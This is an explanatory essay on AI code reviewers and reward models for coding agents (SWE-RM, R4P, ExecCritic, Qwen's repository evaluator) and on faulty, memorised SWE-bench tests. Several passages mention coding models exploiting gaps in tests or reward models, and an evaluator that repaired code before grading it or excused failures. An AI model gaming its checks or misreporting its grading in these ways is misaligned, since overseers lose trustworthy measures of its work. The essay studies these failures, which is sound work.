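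The comment-value rule leaves this risk out because it assumes that saying nothing does no harm. If withholding a correct comment leads the reassured reader to check less carefully and lose another 20 minutes on average, a correct comment in the first example is worth 80 minutes instead of 60, and the probability needed to justify commenting falls from 0.27 to 0.21. A reviewer whose users have come to depend on it should therefore comment more often than one whose users still read everything.

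Adding comments can't solve the whole problem, because the reviewer can't comment on a bug it hasn't noticed. But it could report what it examined, such as the files it opened and the tests it ran. A grader would then know that "no problems found" covered the nightly billing job but not the annual one. OpenAI still describes Codex as an additional reviewer that does not replace human review, and Srikanth repeated this in July 2026. By then, OpenAI's weekly pull requests had more than doubled since late 2025.

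### Sending a change back for revision

In SWE-Review, from July 2026, the reviewer model accepts or rejects a change and sends its comments back to the coding model for revision. No person has to act on each comment, so false alarms take up no human attention. But a false alarm can still lead the coding model to break correct code, as in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

Whether such a loop helps depends on both the reviewer and the coding model. Suppose 60 of 100 changes are sound, and the reviewer rejects 30 of the 40 faulty changes and 10 of the sound ones. If the coding model then repairs 10 of the rejected faulty changes and breaks 2 of the rejected sound ones, 68 changes are sound at the end. If it repairs 3 and breaks 4, only 59 are sound, even though the reviewer was just as accurate.

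Tests of similar loops have found small effects. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a chain in which one model wrote code, another reviewed it and a third acted on the comments. The reviewers flagged legitimate issues, but the average score on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of repository problems, did not change significantly.

*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) gave a model written procedures for checking its assumptions, then had it review and revise its solutions to the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The second pass fixed 8 failed solutions and broke 2 that had passed, raising the number of problems solved from 407 to 413. It also changed 86 solutions that passed both before and after. In a separate comparison on 44 problems, the model solved 33 with this guided review, 33 with no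 review, and 32 with an ordinary review.

Strong coding models already solve most of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so a reviewer has few failures to correct and many correct solutions to leave alone. With four correct solutions for every faulty one, even a low rate of false rejections can cancel out the gains from repairs.

### ExecCritic, a reviewer that writes tests

A reviewer can also state its objection as a test. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write tests for a reported bug and another to fix the bug. The test writer works from the bug report and the original repository, without seeing the proposed fix. Its test must fail on the original code, since that code still contains the bug. The coding model can then revise its fix up to five times, but can't edit the test.

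The separation addresses a common weakness of coding models that check their own work. If a model doesn't account for empty lists, it can write a fix that works only for non-empty lists and a test that tries only those, so the test passes and the bug remains. In one example from Django, a tool for building websites, the first fix skipped a required check when it received an empty list. The independent test included that case and failed, and the coding model corrected the condition.

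Bad tests can be worse than no tests. Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified without tests from a second model, but only 57.3% with tests written by another copy of itself. With tests from the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 65.3%. Qwen's own tests probably lowered its score because many of them were wrong. Only 22.2% both failed on the original code and passed on the known correct fix.

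Tao and colleagues then trained the test writer, first to imitate 5,000 examples from a stronger model and then with reinforcement learning. The reward was zero unless a test failed on the original code and passed on the correct fix. For tests that did both, the reward depended on how well they separated other correct fixes from incorrect ones. For example, if a test accepts all four correct fixes and rejects three of the four incorrect ones, its score is the average of 100% and 75%, or 87.5%, and its reward is 0.5. A perfect score gives a reward of 1, and a score below 80% gives 0.2.

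This training raised the share of reliable tests from 22.2% to 62.2%. The model had trained only on Python, and its success rate in other languages ranged from 66.7% on Rust problems to 2.4% on Java.

Tao and colleagues also trained the coding model, and together the two models solved 72.6% of the problems. Most of that gain came from the coding model, which solved 68.3% at the first attempt, before it saw any test results. But a coding model given ordinary training, without the revision loop, did just as well at the first attempt, solving 68.7%. Practice with test feedback mainly made the coding model better at revising its work. After revision it solved 72.6%, compared with 70.3% for the ordinarily trained model. The training rewards came from tests supplied with each problem. When Tao and colleagues replaced the test that guided revision with one the test writer had produced, the final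 result fell to 70.9%.

A human grader could run such a test and see the failure, but someone still has to decide whether it checks for the right behaviour, and one test covers only part of a large change. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests improved its own results on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%, but on SWE-bench Pro only from 61.6% to 62.3%. Feedback from the benchmark's own tests raised the Pro figure to 73.4%, so many fixable errors had remained. Tao and colleagues suggest that the generated tests covered too little. Pro problems have an average of 14 official tests that fail before a correct fix and pass after it, compared with 3 in Verified, while their test writer focuses on one behaviour at a time.

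## SWE-RM, a reward model that compares versions of a change

A test suite usually gives a coding model only a pass or fail for each attempt, however many behaviours the suite covers. A failed attempt that missed a single special case scores the same as one that edited the wrong file. Two passing attempts also score the same, even if one is a clean three-line fix and the other copies the same code into five places.

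Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* that only 28% of the small changes they examined in popular open-source Python projects came with tests. Where tests exist, they may be wrong, and running them takes time. On SWE-bench Verified, testing one fix took an average of 50 seconds on a 64-core server.

### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainer

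For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review AI-written changes. They reviewed 296 pull requests that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. These covered 95 problems and came from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and METR did not tell them who had written each change.

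The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so their verdicts are noisy. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate would become an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than the models' test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve half of the problems that take a person about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests, but that figure fell to about 8 minutes if success meant acceptance by the maintainers.

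Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, even though they passed the tests. Each model had only one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, could not respond to comments. METR expects that better instructions could remove many of the faults. The study covers small changes, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines. In training, a reward based only on these tests would not encourage a coding model to prefer the changes a maintainer would merge.

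### How SWE-RM scores an attempt

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, present a reward model that scores an attempt without running any code. Most of them work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and *SWE-RM* appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The reward model reads the whole trajectory, including the request, the coding model's commands and edits, and what each tool returned. The final diff comes last. It then answers YES or NO to the question of whether the coding model resolved the request. The score comes from the probabilities that it gives to the two answers:

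r = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If SWE-RM gives YES a probability of 0.72 and NO a probability of 0.24, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.24) = 0.75. SWE-RM scores each attempt separately, so developers compare two versions by comparing their scores.

To get training data, Shum and colleagues had two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4 make over 400,000 attempts at problems from four public collections. About 100,000 attempts, from roughly 170 repositories, were usable. They labeled an attempt YES if it passed the tests that had failed before the official fix, and NO otherwise.

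SWE-RM needs no tests when it scores an attempt, but it learned about correctness entirely from tests. Shum and colleagues removed problems that no attempt had solved, because the tests for those problems might be unfair, and they expect a large and varied data set to average out many of the remaining errors. That should work for random errors, but not for the faults that METR's maintainers objected to, because clumsy code routinely passes tests.

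SWE-RM is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. It uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so it takes less compute to run than its size suggests. It can process 256,000 tokens at once. Most earlier reward models of this kind could process 32,000, which is enough for only 12.5% of the trajectories in one of Shum and colleagues' tests. A limit of 128,000 covered 99.5%. When the reward model chose among 32 attempts at each problem, raising the limit from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens increased the share of problems solved from 67.4% to 74.4%.

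### Two reward models with the same favourite

Developers often evaluate a reward model by best-of-N selection, in which a coding model makes N attempts and the reward model picks one. Shum and colleagues trained two early reward models, A and B, that did almost equally well at this, raising the share of problems solved by 4.7 and 4.5 points respectively. They then used each one to train a coding model. The coding model improved steadily with A, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

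Selection depends only on which attempt gets the highest score, whereas reinforcement learning uses all the scores. In the invented example below, reward models C and D score four attempts at the same problem. Their scores agree on the two correct attempts and differ on the two failures. The last two columns show how strongly training would encourage (+) or discourage (−) each attempt. These values come from the formula used in CTRL's training, which compares each score with the group's average.

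| Attempt | Correct? | Score from C | Score from D | Effect of C | Effect of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | +1.41 | +1.34 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.47 | −1.34 |
| 3 | No | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.78 | +0.45 |
| 4 | No | 0.1 | 0.7 | −1.09 | −0.45 |

Both reward models pick attempt 1, so they score the same on a selection test. But training with D discourages the second correct attempt as strongly as it encourages the first, and it also encourages one of the failed attempts.

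Shum and colleagues use two further measures to detect such differences. The first is classification accuracy, measured as the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The example has four such pairs. C orders all four correctly, so its AUC is 1. D orders two correctly, so its AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. The real reward model A had an AUC 0.095 higher than B's.

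The second is calibration, or whether a score can be read as a probability. If a reward model gives 100 attempts a score of 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct. To measure the error, Shum and colleagues sort attempts into ten bands by score and compute

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − average scoreₘ|

where nₘ is the number of attempts in band m, n is the total, and accuracyₘ is the share of attempts in the band that are correct. Suppose that 100 attempts have an average score of 0.9 but only 60 are correct, and another 300 have an average score of 0.2 and 60 are correct. The first band is off by 0.3 and the second is exactly right, so the expected calibration error is 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075. A's error was about a third of B's.

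The argument for calibration is weaker than the one for classification accuracy. Shum and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes that training uses the scores directly as rewards, but their experiments first subtract the group's average score. A reward model that scored every attempt 0.1 too high would be badly calibrated, but the subtraction would remove the error before it affected training. Calibration errors do harm when they are uneven, such as when a reward model overrates one style of wrong answer.

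The comparison of A and B also doesn't show which property caused the collapse. The two learned from the same number of examples, but A's came from several coding models and problem collections, with two correct attempts for every incorrect one, while B's came from one coding model and one collection, with four incorrect attempts for every correct one. The comparison is stronger evidence that selection results are a poor guide to which reward model to train with. Another experiment by Shum and colleagues supports this. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, a reward model trained with four incorrect attempts per correct one was slightly better at selection than one trained with more correct attempts than incorrect ones (71.8% against 71.0%), but its calibration error was more than twice as large.

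### Gains from selection and from training

With the finished SWE-RM choosing among 32 attempts, Qwen3-Coder-Flash solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.6% for a single attempt. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max rose from 67.0% to 74.6%. The best alternative tested, which ranks attempts by running model-written tests, reached 54.6% with Flash and 67.6% with Max.

When Shum and colleagues trained reward models on fewer than 5,000 examples, results sometimes got worse as the number of attempts grew. Each additional attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to get a mistakenly high score, and one such score can be enough to get the wrong answer selected.

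Selection also leaves the coding model as it was, and someone has to pay for 32 attempts every time. Shum and colleagues therefore also used SWE-RM to train a smaller coding model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They added its score to the test result:

| Outcome of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 1 + score |
| Fails the tests | score |
| Does not finish | score − 0.5 |

Because SWE-RM's score lies between 0 and 1, a passing attempt gets between 1 and 2, and a failing one gets between 0 and 1. SWE-RM therefore can't rank a failing attempt above a passing one and only ranks attempts with the same test result. This is most useful when all 16 attempts at a problem fail, since the tests alone would then give the coding model nothing to learn from.

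After training on tests alone, the coding model solved 51.8% of SWE-bench Verified at the first attempt. With SWE-RM added, it solved 54.8%. The 3 points amount to 15 problems out of 500, and chance could produce a difference of that size. But the combined reward also came out ahead on four other benchmarks:

| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
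|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| A poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

On these benchmarks, training with SWE-RM alone worked about as well as training with tests alone, which is encouraging for the many changes that have no tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding model improved faster at first with SWE-RM alone than with tests alone, but its progress weakened later. Shum and colleagues attribute this to errors in the scores. The last row shows how much a bad reward model can harm training. Poor calibration may not be the main reason, though, because that reward model was also trained on only 5,000 examples and had a lower AUC.

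All of these results are based on passed tests. No maintainer reviewed the trained model's code, so the 3-point gain doesn't show whether more of its changes were fit to merge. A reward model that predicted maintainers' verdicts would need far more verdicts than the few hundred METR collected, which is one reason to look at what developers keep or correct in their everyday work.

### Where SWE-bench Verified stands now

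OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older collection and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and memorised answers.

OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called get_annotation, a name the problem description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description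 left out. One official fix for a mathematics library dealt with three separate issues, and its tests cover all three, but the description given to the coding model covers only one.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the official fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. For one of them, the model used its knowledge of a later Django version in its reasoning to identify a parameter that the tests required.

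Scores have since risen so high that they are hard to interpret. A commenter on LessWrong's *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* notes that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, up from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 problems in total, so it must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. It may have remembered the fixes or been very good at guessing what the tests required, and there is no way to tell which from the score.

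OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its July 2026 *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after an audit suggested that about 30% of Pro's problems were broken too. Some of Pro's tests check so little that incomplete fixes pass. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) points out that companies still publish scores on both benchmarks, sometimes with a footnote about memorisation. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with a record of what auditors checked and removed, and of any unstated requirements in the tests.

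These problems weaken some of Shum and colleagues' results more than others. The 3-point training gain comes from comparing two copies of the same starting model, which had seen the same material before this training, so memorisation is unlikely to explain much of it. Memorisation could explain more of the selection gains, because SWE-RM is built on a language model that may have seen the official fixes and may recognise an attempt that resembles one.

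Newer benchmarks try to grade changes more as a maintainer would. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 requests that working engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects. The grading gives partial credit, and some requirements are mandatory because a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. For nearly half of the tasks, the grading must also correctly classify sample solutions, including lazy and deliberately deceptive ones. The typical reference solution changes 471 lines. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 67.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%.

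### R4P, which reads four attempts together

Xu and colleagues' reward model, R4P, came out in October 2025, two months before SWE-RM. Its input is the problem description and four proposed diffs, without the trajectories or the rest of the repository. It writes out its reasoning about all four, then lists the ones it classifies as correct. During training, its reward was the share of the four classifications that matched the test results.

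Judging attempts together helps because a wrong diff often looks plausible by itself, and models that judged single diffs accepted too many wrong ones. A second diff can reveal the mistake by editing a place that the first one missed, or by handling a missing value that the first one doesn't. Before R4P's training, its base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, judged 55.9% of diffs correctly one at a time and 61.9% in groups of four.

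Training raised accuracy to 72.2%. The test set had 1,340 diffs, four for each of 335 SWE-bench Verified problems. About half were correct, so guessing would score 50%. On the same test, GPT-5 scored 76.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.6%. R4P was more accurate on longer changes, and did best when the four diffs for a problem were either very similar or very different.

One published example concerns Django's middleware, the components that handle each web request in turn. Django converted its request handler to suit a component before checking whether it would use that component. If it skipped the component, the converted handler stayed in place and broke the next one. Two of the four diffs correctly kept the converted handler in a temporary variable until Django had accepted the component. The other two set up the component before converting the handler, so the component received the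 wrong kind of handler. R4P accepted both correct diffs and rejected one of the wrong ones, but it accepted the other because its reasoning got the order of the steps wrong. A grader could check R4P's reasoning against the diff, whereas SWE-RM gives only a number. Neither team tested whether its reward model helps people judge code.

Xu and colleagues also trained a coding model based on Qwen3-32B with R4P as the only source of reward. An attempt earned 1 if R4P accepted it and 0 if not, so, like test results, this reward can't distinguish between two accepted attempts. The coding model could search and edit files but not run them. After training, it solved 26.2% of SWE-bench Verified, which Xu and colleagues report as a 10.0% improvement over the original model. It solved 32.8% when R4P chose among 16 attempts. R4P took less than a second per diff.

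R4P can be useful for training even though it misjudges more than a quarter of diffs. On a test set that is half correct, 72.2% accuracy means that it accepts correct diffs about 44 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so on average it gives correct attempts higher rewards. This advantage may not last, because coding models can learn to exploit gaps in tests and could also learn to exploit R4P's errors, since R4P stays fixed while the coding model changes. Xu and colleagues suggest checking R4P from time to time against problems with good tests and retraining it where its judgments differ from the test results. They do not see it as a replacement for such tests, which also supplied the labels for its training.

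## Qwen's evaluator for applications written from scratch

SWE-RM and R4P judge small changes to existing projects. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, addresses the harder case, in which a coding model builds a complete repository from only a written specification. A reviewer model then has to grade the whole repository without an earlier version to compare it to or tests from a maintainer. The paper also covers training on developers' feedback and defences against reward hacking.

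### From a specification to two scores

The Qwen team decided against relying on human-written tests. A single repository can need hundreds of them, and each way of building an application has special cases that nobody could have anticipated. The team uses a language model instead, which it calls the evaluator. The evaluator turns the specification into a checklist of requirements, checks the repository against each item and reports two scores. One is the checklist pass rate:

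pass rate = items that pass / all items on the checklist

The other is an overall score, apparently out of 10, where 8 or more means acceptable work. The team added it because some checklist items matter much more than others. Suppose a specification describes a library for reading and editing calendar files, and the evaluator derives 20 items from it. Nineteen pass, but the last fails because the installer leaves out a folder, so the library crashes as soon as anyone tries to use it. The pass rate is 95%, but the library is useless, and a sensible overall score might be 2.

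### How the team tested the evaluator

To check whether the scores were meaningful, the Qwen team needed repositories whose quality it could measure another way. It took them from *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built from 104 open-source Python libraries of 300 to 120,000 lines. For each library, annotators used the code to write a specification, averaging about 18,800 tokens, of the functions the library must offer and how they should behave. A coding model works from this specification alone, without seeing the library's original test suite, which is used to grade the result.

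When the benchmark came out in December 2025, the best model passed about 40% of the tests on average, and about 25% for libraries of 4,000 lines or more. No model passed every test for more than five libraries. Many failures had little to do with the code's logic. For example, files could not import one another, or a function's signature did not match the one in the tests.

The Qwen team collected repositories that six models had written for these specifications. It kept up to four per library, chosen to differ as much as possible in their test results. The evaluator scored them without seeing the tests, and the team compared these scores with the share of tests each repository passed.

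Suppose that four repositories pass 70%, 60%, 30% and 10% of the hidden tests, and the evaluator gives them 7, 8, 5 and 3. *Best-of-N accuracy* is the share of libraries for which the repository with the evaluator's highest score is also the best by the tests. Here the evaluator picked the second-best, which counts as a miss. Random picks among four would be right about 25% of the time. The *regret* is the difference in test pass rate between the best repository and the chosen one, here 0.10. *Kendall's τ* compares the evaluator's order with the tests' order for every pair of repositories. Five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

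NL2Repo's hidden tests are an imperfect measure of whether a repository meets its specification. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 newer models on NL2Repo, and the models fully solved between 7.7% and 22.1% of the tasks. The same models solved between 11.7% and 67.7% of the tasks in E2E-SWE, Meta's own benchmark for writing repositories from scratch, even though its original projects are typically larger than NL2Repo's. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2% there and 7.7% on NL2Repo. Ding and colleagues had repeatedly checked that each of their own tests followed from the specification, and they suggest that vague requirements and overly strict tests make many NL2Repo tasks effectively unsolvable. If so, an evaluator that correctly judged a repository by its specification would still disagree with some of the tests. This probably has little effect on Qwen's comparison, because one unfair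 test prevents a full pass but barely changes the share of tests passed.

### How the evaluator went wrong

The Qwen team first prompted the evaluator, a Qwen-Plus model, to check each item by reviewing the code. The evaluator often read the files without running anything, much like the reviewers in CRBugBench. When it did write tests, they were too few or too simple to expose real bugs, so it gave passing marks to code that looked plausible but didn't work. The team revised the prompt to address this, and then revised it four more times.

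After the first revision, the evaluator ran tests, but mostly on single functions. A repository could still score well when the application as a whole failed, for instance because dependencies conflicted or two parts used the same name. The second revision therefore focused on end-to-end checks, which test the application as a user would run it.

The third revision dealt with what the team calls role confusion. Sometimes the evaluator fixed bugs in the code before grading it, so it graded a different version from the one the coding model had written. Sometimes it ran the tests that the coding model had left in the repository instead of writing its own. When a test failed, it could also argue that the code's different behaviour was acceptable.

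The fourth revision addressed the evaluator's tendency to read large parts of the codebase when it needed only the entry points and the descriptions of how to call each function. The extra reading filled its context window and drew its attention away from the relevant code. A fifth revision added long lists of forbidden commands and more procedural rules, and made most results worse.

| Prompt | Problem addressed | Best-of-N accuracy | Regret | Kendall's τ | Correlation of overall score with tests | Correlation of pass rate with tests |
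|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Reading without running | 57.9% | 0.086 | 0.379 | 0.489 | 0.503 |
| v2 | No end-to-end check | 63.9% | 0.088 | 0.420 | 0.525 | 0.623 |
| v3 | Repairing or excusing the code | 62.4% | 0.081 | 0.440 | 0.556 | 0.599 |
| v4 | Reading too much | 67.4% | 0.089 | 0.473 | 0.598 | 0.562 |
| v5 | Rules not detailed enough | 59.6% | 0.098 | 0.471 | 0.541 | 0.516 |

The table has no row for the original prompt, so it doesn't show how much the evaluator gained from running code, which one would expect to be the most useful change.

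From v1 to v4, accuracy rose by 9.5 points, but regret stayed about the same because the evaluator's wrong picks, though fewer, were worse. The average loss per wrong pick, calculated by dividing the regret by the share of wrong picks, rose from about 20 percentage points of tests passed to about 27. A developer who used the evaluator to choose one repository per specification would have ended up with code of about the same average quality under either prompt.

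The accuracy figures are also noisy. With 104 libraries, each figure has a standard error of almost 5 points. The Qwen team adopted v4 and later ran it again with what seems to be the same model, and accuracy was 62.6% instead of 67.4%. Some decline is likely when researchers pick the best of five noisy results and repeat the measurement. Better evidence of progress is that τ and the overall score's correlation with the tests both rose at every step up to v4.

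The team concludes from v5 that moderately detailed rules help a weaker evaluator, but too many rules overwhelm it. That is plausible, but τ hardly changed between v4 and v5, and the team tried v5 only with Qwen-Plus. A stronger model might be able to follow the longer rules.

### Whether the overall score is the better one

*The Verification Horizon* states that the overall score correlates with the hidden tests consistently better than the pass rate does, and uses this to justify making the overall score the main training signal. But the paper's own results show this advantage only with v4 and v5. With v1, v2 and v3, the pass rate correlated better, by as much as 0.10. The highest correlation in the table, 0.623, is for the pass rate with v2. A second, rank-based correlation measure in the paper shows the same pattern.

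With v4, the overall score was also ahead of the pass rate for all four models the team tried as evaluators, but only by 0.01 to 0.05. The overall score is a reasonable choice for that prompt, but the results don't establish that a general impression of a repository is more reliable than a count of its working features. The pass rate is also easier for a person to check, because they can rerun a single item.

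By share of tests passed, v4 was the best filter at a cut-off of 8 but not at 9, although the paper says it was best at both. At 8, the repositories it kept passed 62.5% of tests, the largest share. At 9, they passed 62.4%, less than those kept by v1 (72.5%), v2 or v5. These groups contain 30 repositories or fewer, so the differences may mean little.

### Four models as evaluators

The Qwen team then gave prompt v4 to four models. The last column shows how many repositories scored at least 8 and what share of the hidden tests they passed on average.

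| Evaluator | Best-of-N accuracy | Regret | Kendall's τ | Correlation of overall score with tests | Repositories scoring 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 0.052 | 0.579 | 0.708 | 139 (61.5%) |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 0.054 | 0.553 | 0.675 | 129 (59.5%) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 0.080 | 0.493 | 0.596 | 133 (61.0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 0.087 | 0.420 | 0.549 | 118 (61.1%) |

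Using a better model reduced regret, which revising the prompt had not done. Claude Opus 4.7 was also the most stable, while the accuracy of Qwen 3.7 Plus varied by about 10 points either way between runs. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated using a reviewer to choose from many attempts. When the reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, choosing the attempt it scored highest brought half the improvement of using a perfect reviewer. By that rule, the four evaluators' correlations would give between 55% and 71% of the possible improvement.

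Attempts may be harder to judge in real training. The team chose repositories that differed widely in quality and came from several coding models, whereas training attempts often come from a single model and may be much closer in quality.

The scores in the filter column hardly vary. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much worse than Qwen 3.7 Plus at picking the best repository, but the repositories DeepSeek accepted passed slightly more tests. The 1.6-point difference could easily be due to chance, but Qwen's more accurate ranking did not make it a better filter.

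This may be partly because the ranking measures compare repositories written for the same library, whereas a filter applies one cut-off to all libraries. Suppose two repositories for a difficult library pass 40% and 30% of their tests, and an evaluator scores them 9 and 8. Two repositories for an easy library pass 90% and 80%, and the evaluator scores them 7 and 6. It has ranked both pairs correctly, but a filter with a cut-off of 8 would keep the two worse repositories and discard the two better ones.

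### What different kinds of training need

The Qwen team argues that the right evaluator depends on how developers will use its scores. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, a model produces many attempts, the evaluator discards the weaker ones, and developers train a coding model to imitate the rest. The evaluator mainly has to keep bad work out when there are plenty of attempts, but it must also avoid discarding good work when there are few.

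In an invented example, 40% of attempts are good. From every 100 attempts, a strict evaluator accepts 10 good ones and 1 bad one, and a lenient evaluator accepts 36 good ones and 12 bad ones. With 20,000 attempts, the strict evaluator accepts 2,200, of which 91% are good, and these may be enough for training. With 1,000 attempts, the strict evaluator accepts only 110, while the lenient one accepts 480. A quarter of the 480 are bad, but the coding model may well learn more from the 480 than from the 110.

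In reinforcement learning, the ranking of all the attempts matters, as it did for Shum and colleagues' reward models. The Qwen team adds that the scores must be spread out. A very strict evaluator might give every repository a 2 because all of them have serious faults. Those scores could be fair, but the coding model would learn nothing from them.

Most of the evaluator failures that the Qwen team describes made scores too high, but evaluators can also reject correct work. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check other models' work. These programs rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid solutions, but accepted only between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid ones. Some accepted a bug fix only if it changed a particular place in the code, so they rejected correct fixes made elsewhere.

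The two results are compatible if one considers when the judging happens. A checking program has to be finished before it is run on any solution, so it can't allow for approaches its writer didn't think of. Qwen's evaluator examines each repository directly, so it can allow for an unusual design, but it can also wrongly excuse faults.

Yin and colleagues found that 87.9% to 96.0% of the false rejections they analysed came from checking programs that rejected every solution to their task. A developer who filtered training data with such programs would lose entire kinds of task, which could do more harm than losing the same number of attempts at random.

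### The training test

McAleese and colleagues lacked the resources to train a coding model on the judgments their reviewer model had improved. The Qwen team ran a broadly similar test without human graders. It derived specifications from public repositories and had a strong internal model write a full implementation of each. Simple rules removed empty, malformed or unfinished attempts, leaving 19,050. The same internal model then evaluated these, and about half scored 8 or more.

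The team trained Qwen 3.6 Turbo to imitate one of three sets of attempts. The model scored 11.41 before training. Scores are averages of three test runs without internet access, apparently on NL2Repo.

| Training set | Attempts | 150 steps | 300 steps | About 450 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 9,139 | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61 | – |
| Accepted by the evaluator | 9,139 | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52 | – |
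| All attempts | 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

(Training on the two smaller sets ended at step 426. The paper's text gives the number of accepted attempts as 9,294.)

At the end of training, the coding model that learned from accepted attempts was 1.91 points ahead of the one that learned from a random sample. The team takes this as confirmation that the evaluator provides a meaningful signal, but the result is weak evidence for this.

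The main reason is noise in the training itself. The run on all attempts lost 1.99 points between steps 300 and 450, then gained 3.60 by step 600. The data did not change in between, so a difference of about 2 points can arise without any difference in data quality. The filtered set was also behind the random one at step 150. The paper reports one training run per set, and repeating each a few times would have shown whether the filtered set reliably comes out ahead.

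Even taken at face value, the evaluator's contribution was small. Training on the random sample alone raised the score by 10.20 points, 84% of the improvement from the filtered set. Most of the benefit came from imitating a stronger model's work, whether or not the evaluator had approved it.

Training on everything, without the evaluator's filtering, gave the highest score of all. It took about 40% more training steps than training on the filtered set, but filtering required the evaluator to examine all 19,050 repositories to choose which half to keep. Filtering makes most sense when training time is scarcer than evaluation time, or when a larger share of the attempts is bad.

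A higher average score wouldn't prove that the evaluator recognises good code, either. Attempts at easy specifications probably score 8 more often, so the filtered set may contain a different mix of projects from the random one. Comparing accepted and rejected attempts at the same specifications would separate the evaluator's accuracy from the effect of project difficulty. The same model also wrote and judged the attempts, so it may miss its own mistakes, as Codex may when it reviews its own code. The team says reinforcement learning demands the most reliable ranking, but reports no reinforcement learning with this evaluator.

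### Whether checking code is now harder than writing it

Leike's argument for reviewer models rests on the principle that judging work is easier than producing it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives a version of the reasoning behind this principle. Anyone who can recognise a solution can also produce one by trying candidates until one passes, so producing is harder because of the searching it requires. Whether such a search can in general be avoided is an open problem, known as P versus NP.

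*The Verification Horizon* argues that this order is now reversing for coding models. Models write complicated programs with little difficulty, and "reliably verifying them has become the harder problem". One reason it gives is that a specification never states everything a person wants, and people often discover a requirement only when they see a program that violates it. The other is that training widens the gap between what a checker measures and what people want, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

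The paper rates checkers on three qualities: whether they can be used at scale, how much of the user's intention they capture, and whether they stay reliable when a model trains against them. It argues that most existing methods have two of the three. Tests can be used at scale and are fairly robust, but they check only part of what the user wants. Language models that act as judges can also be used at scale and capture more, but a coding model can learn to exploit them. Expert review captures the user's intention and is hard to exploit, but there aren't enough experts.

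A footnote cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide every interesting question about the behaviour of every program. The theorem was equally true when models could barely write a function, so it can't explain a reversal. It also doesn't stop anyone from checking a particular program.

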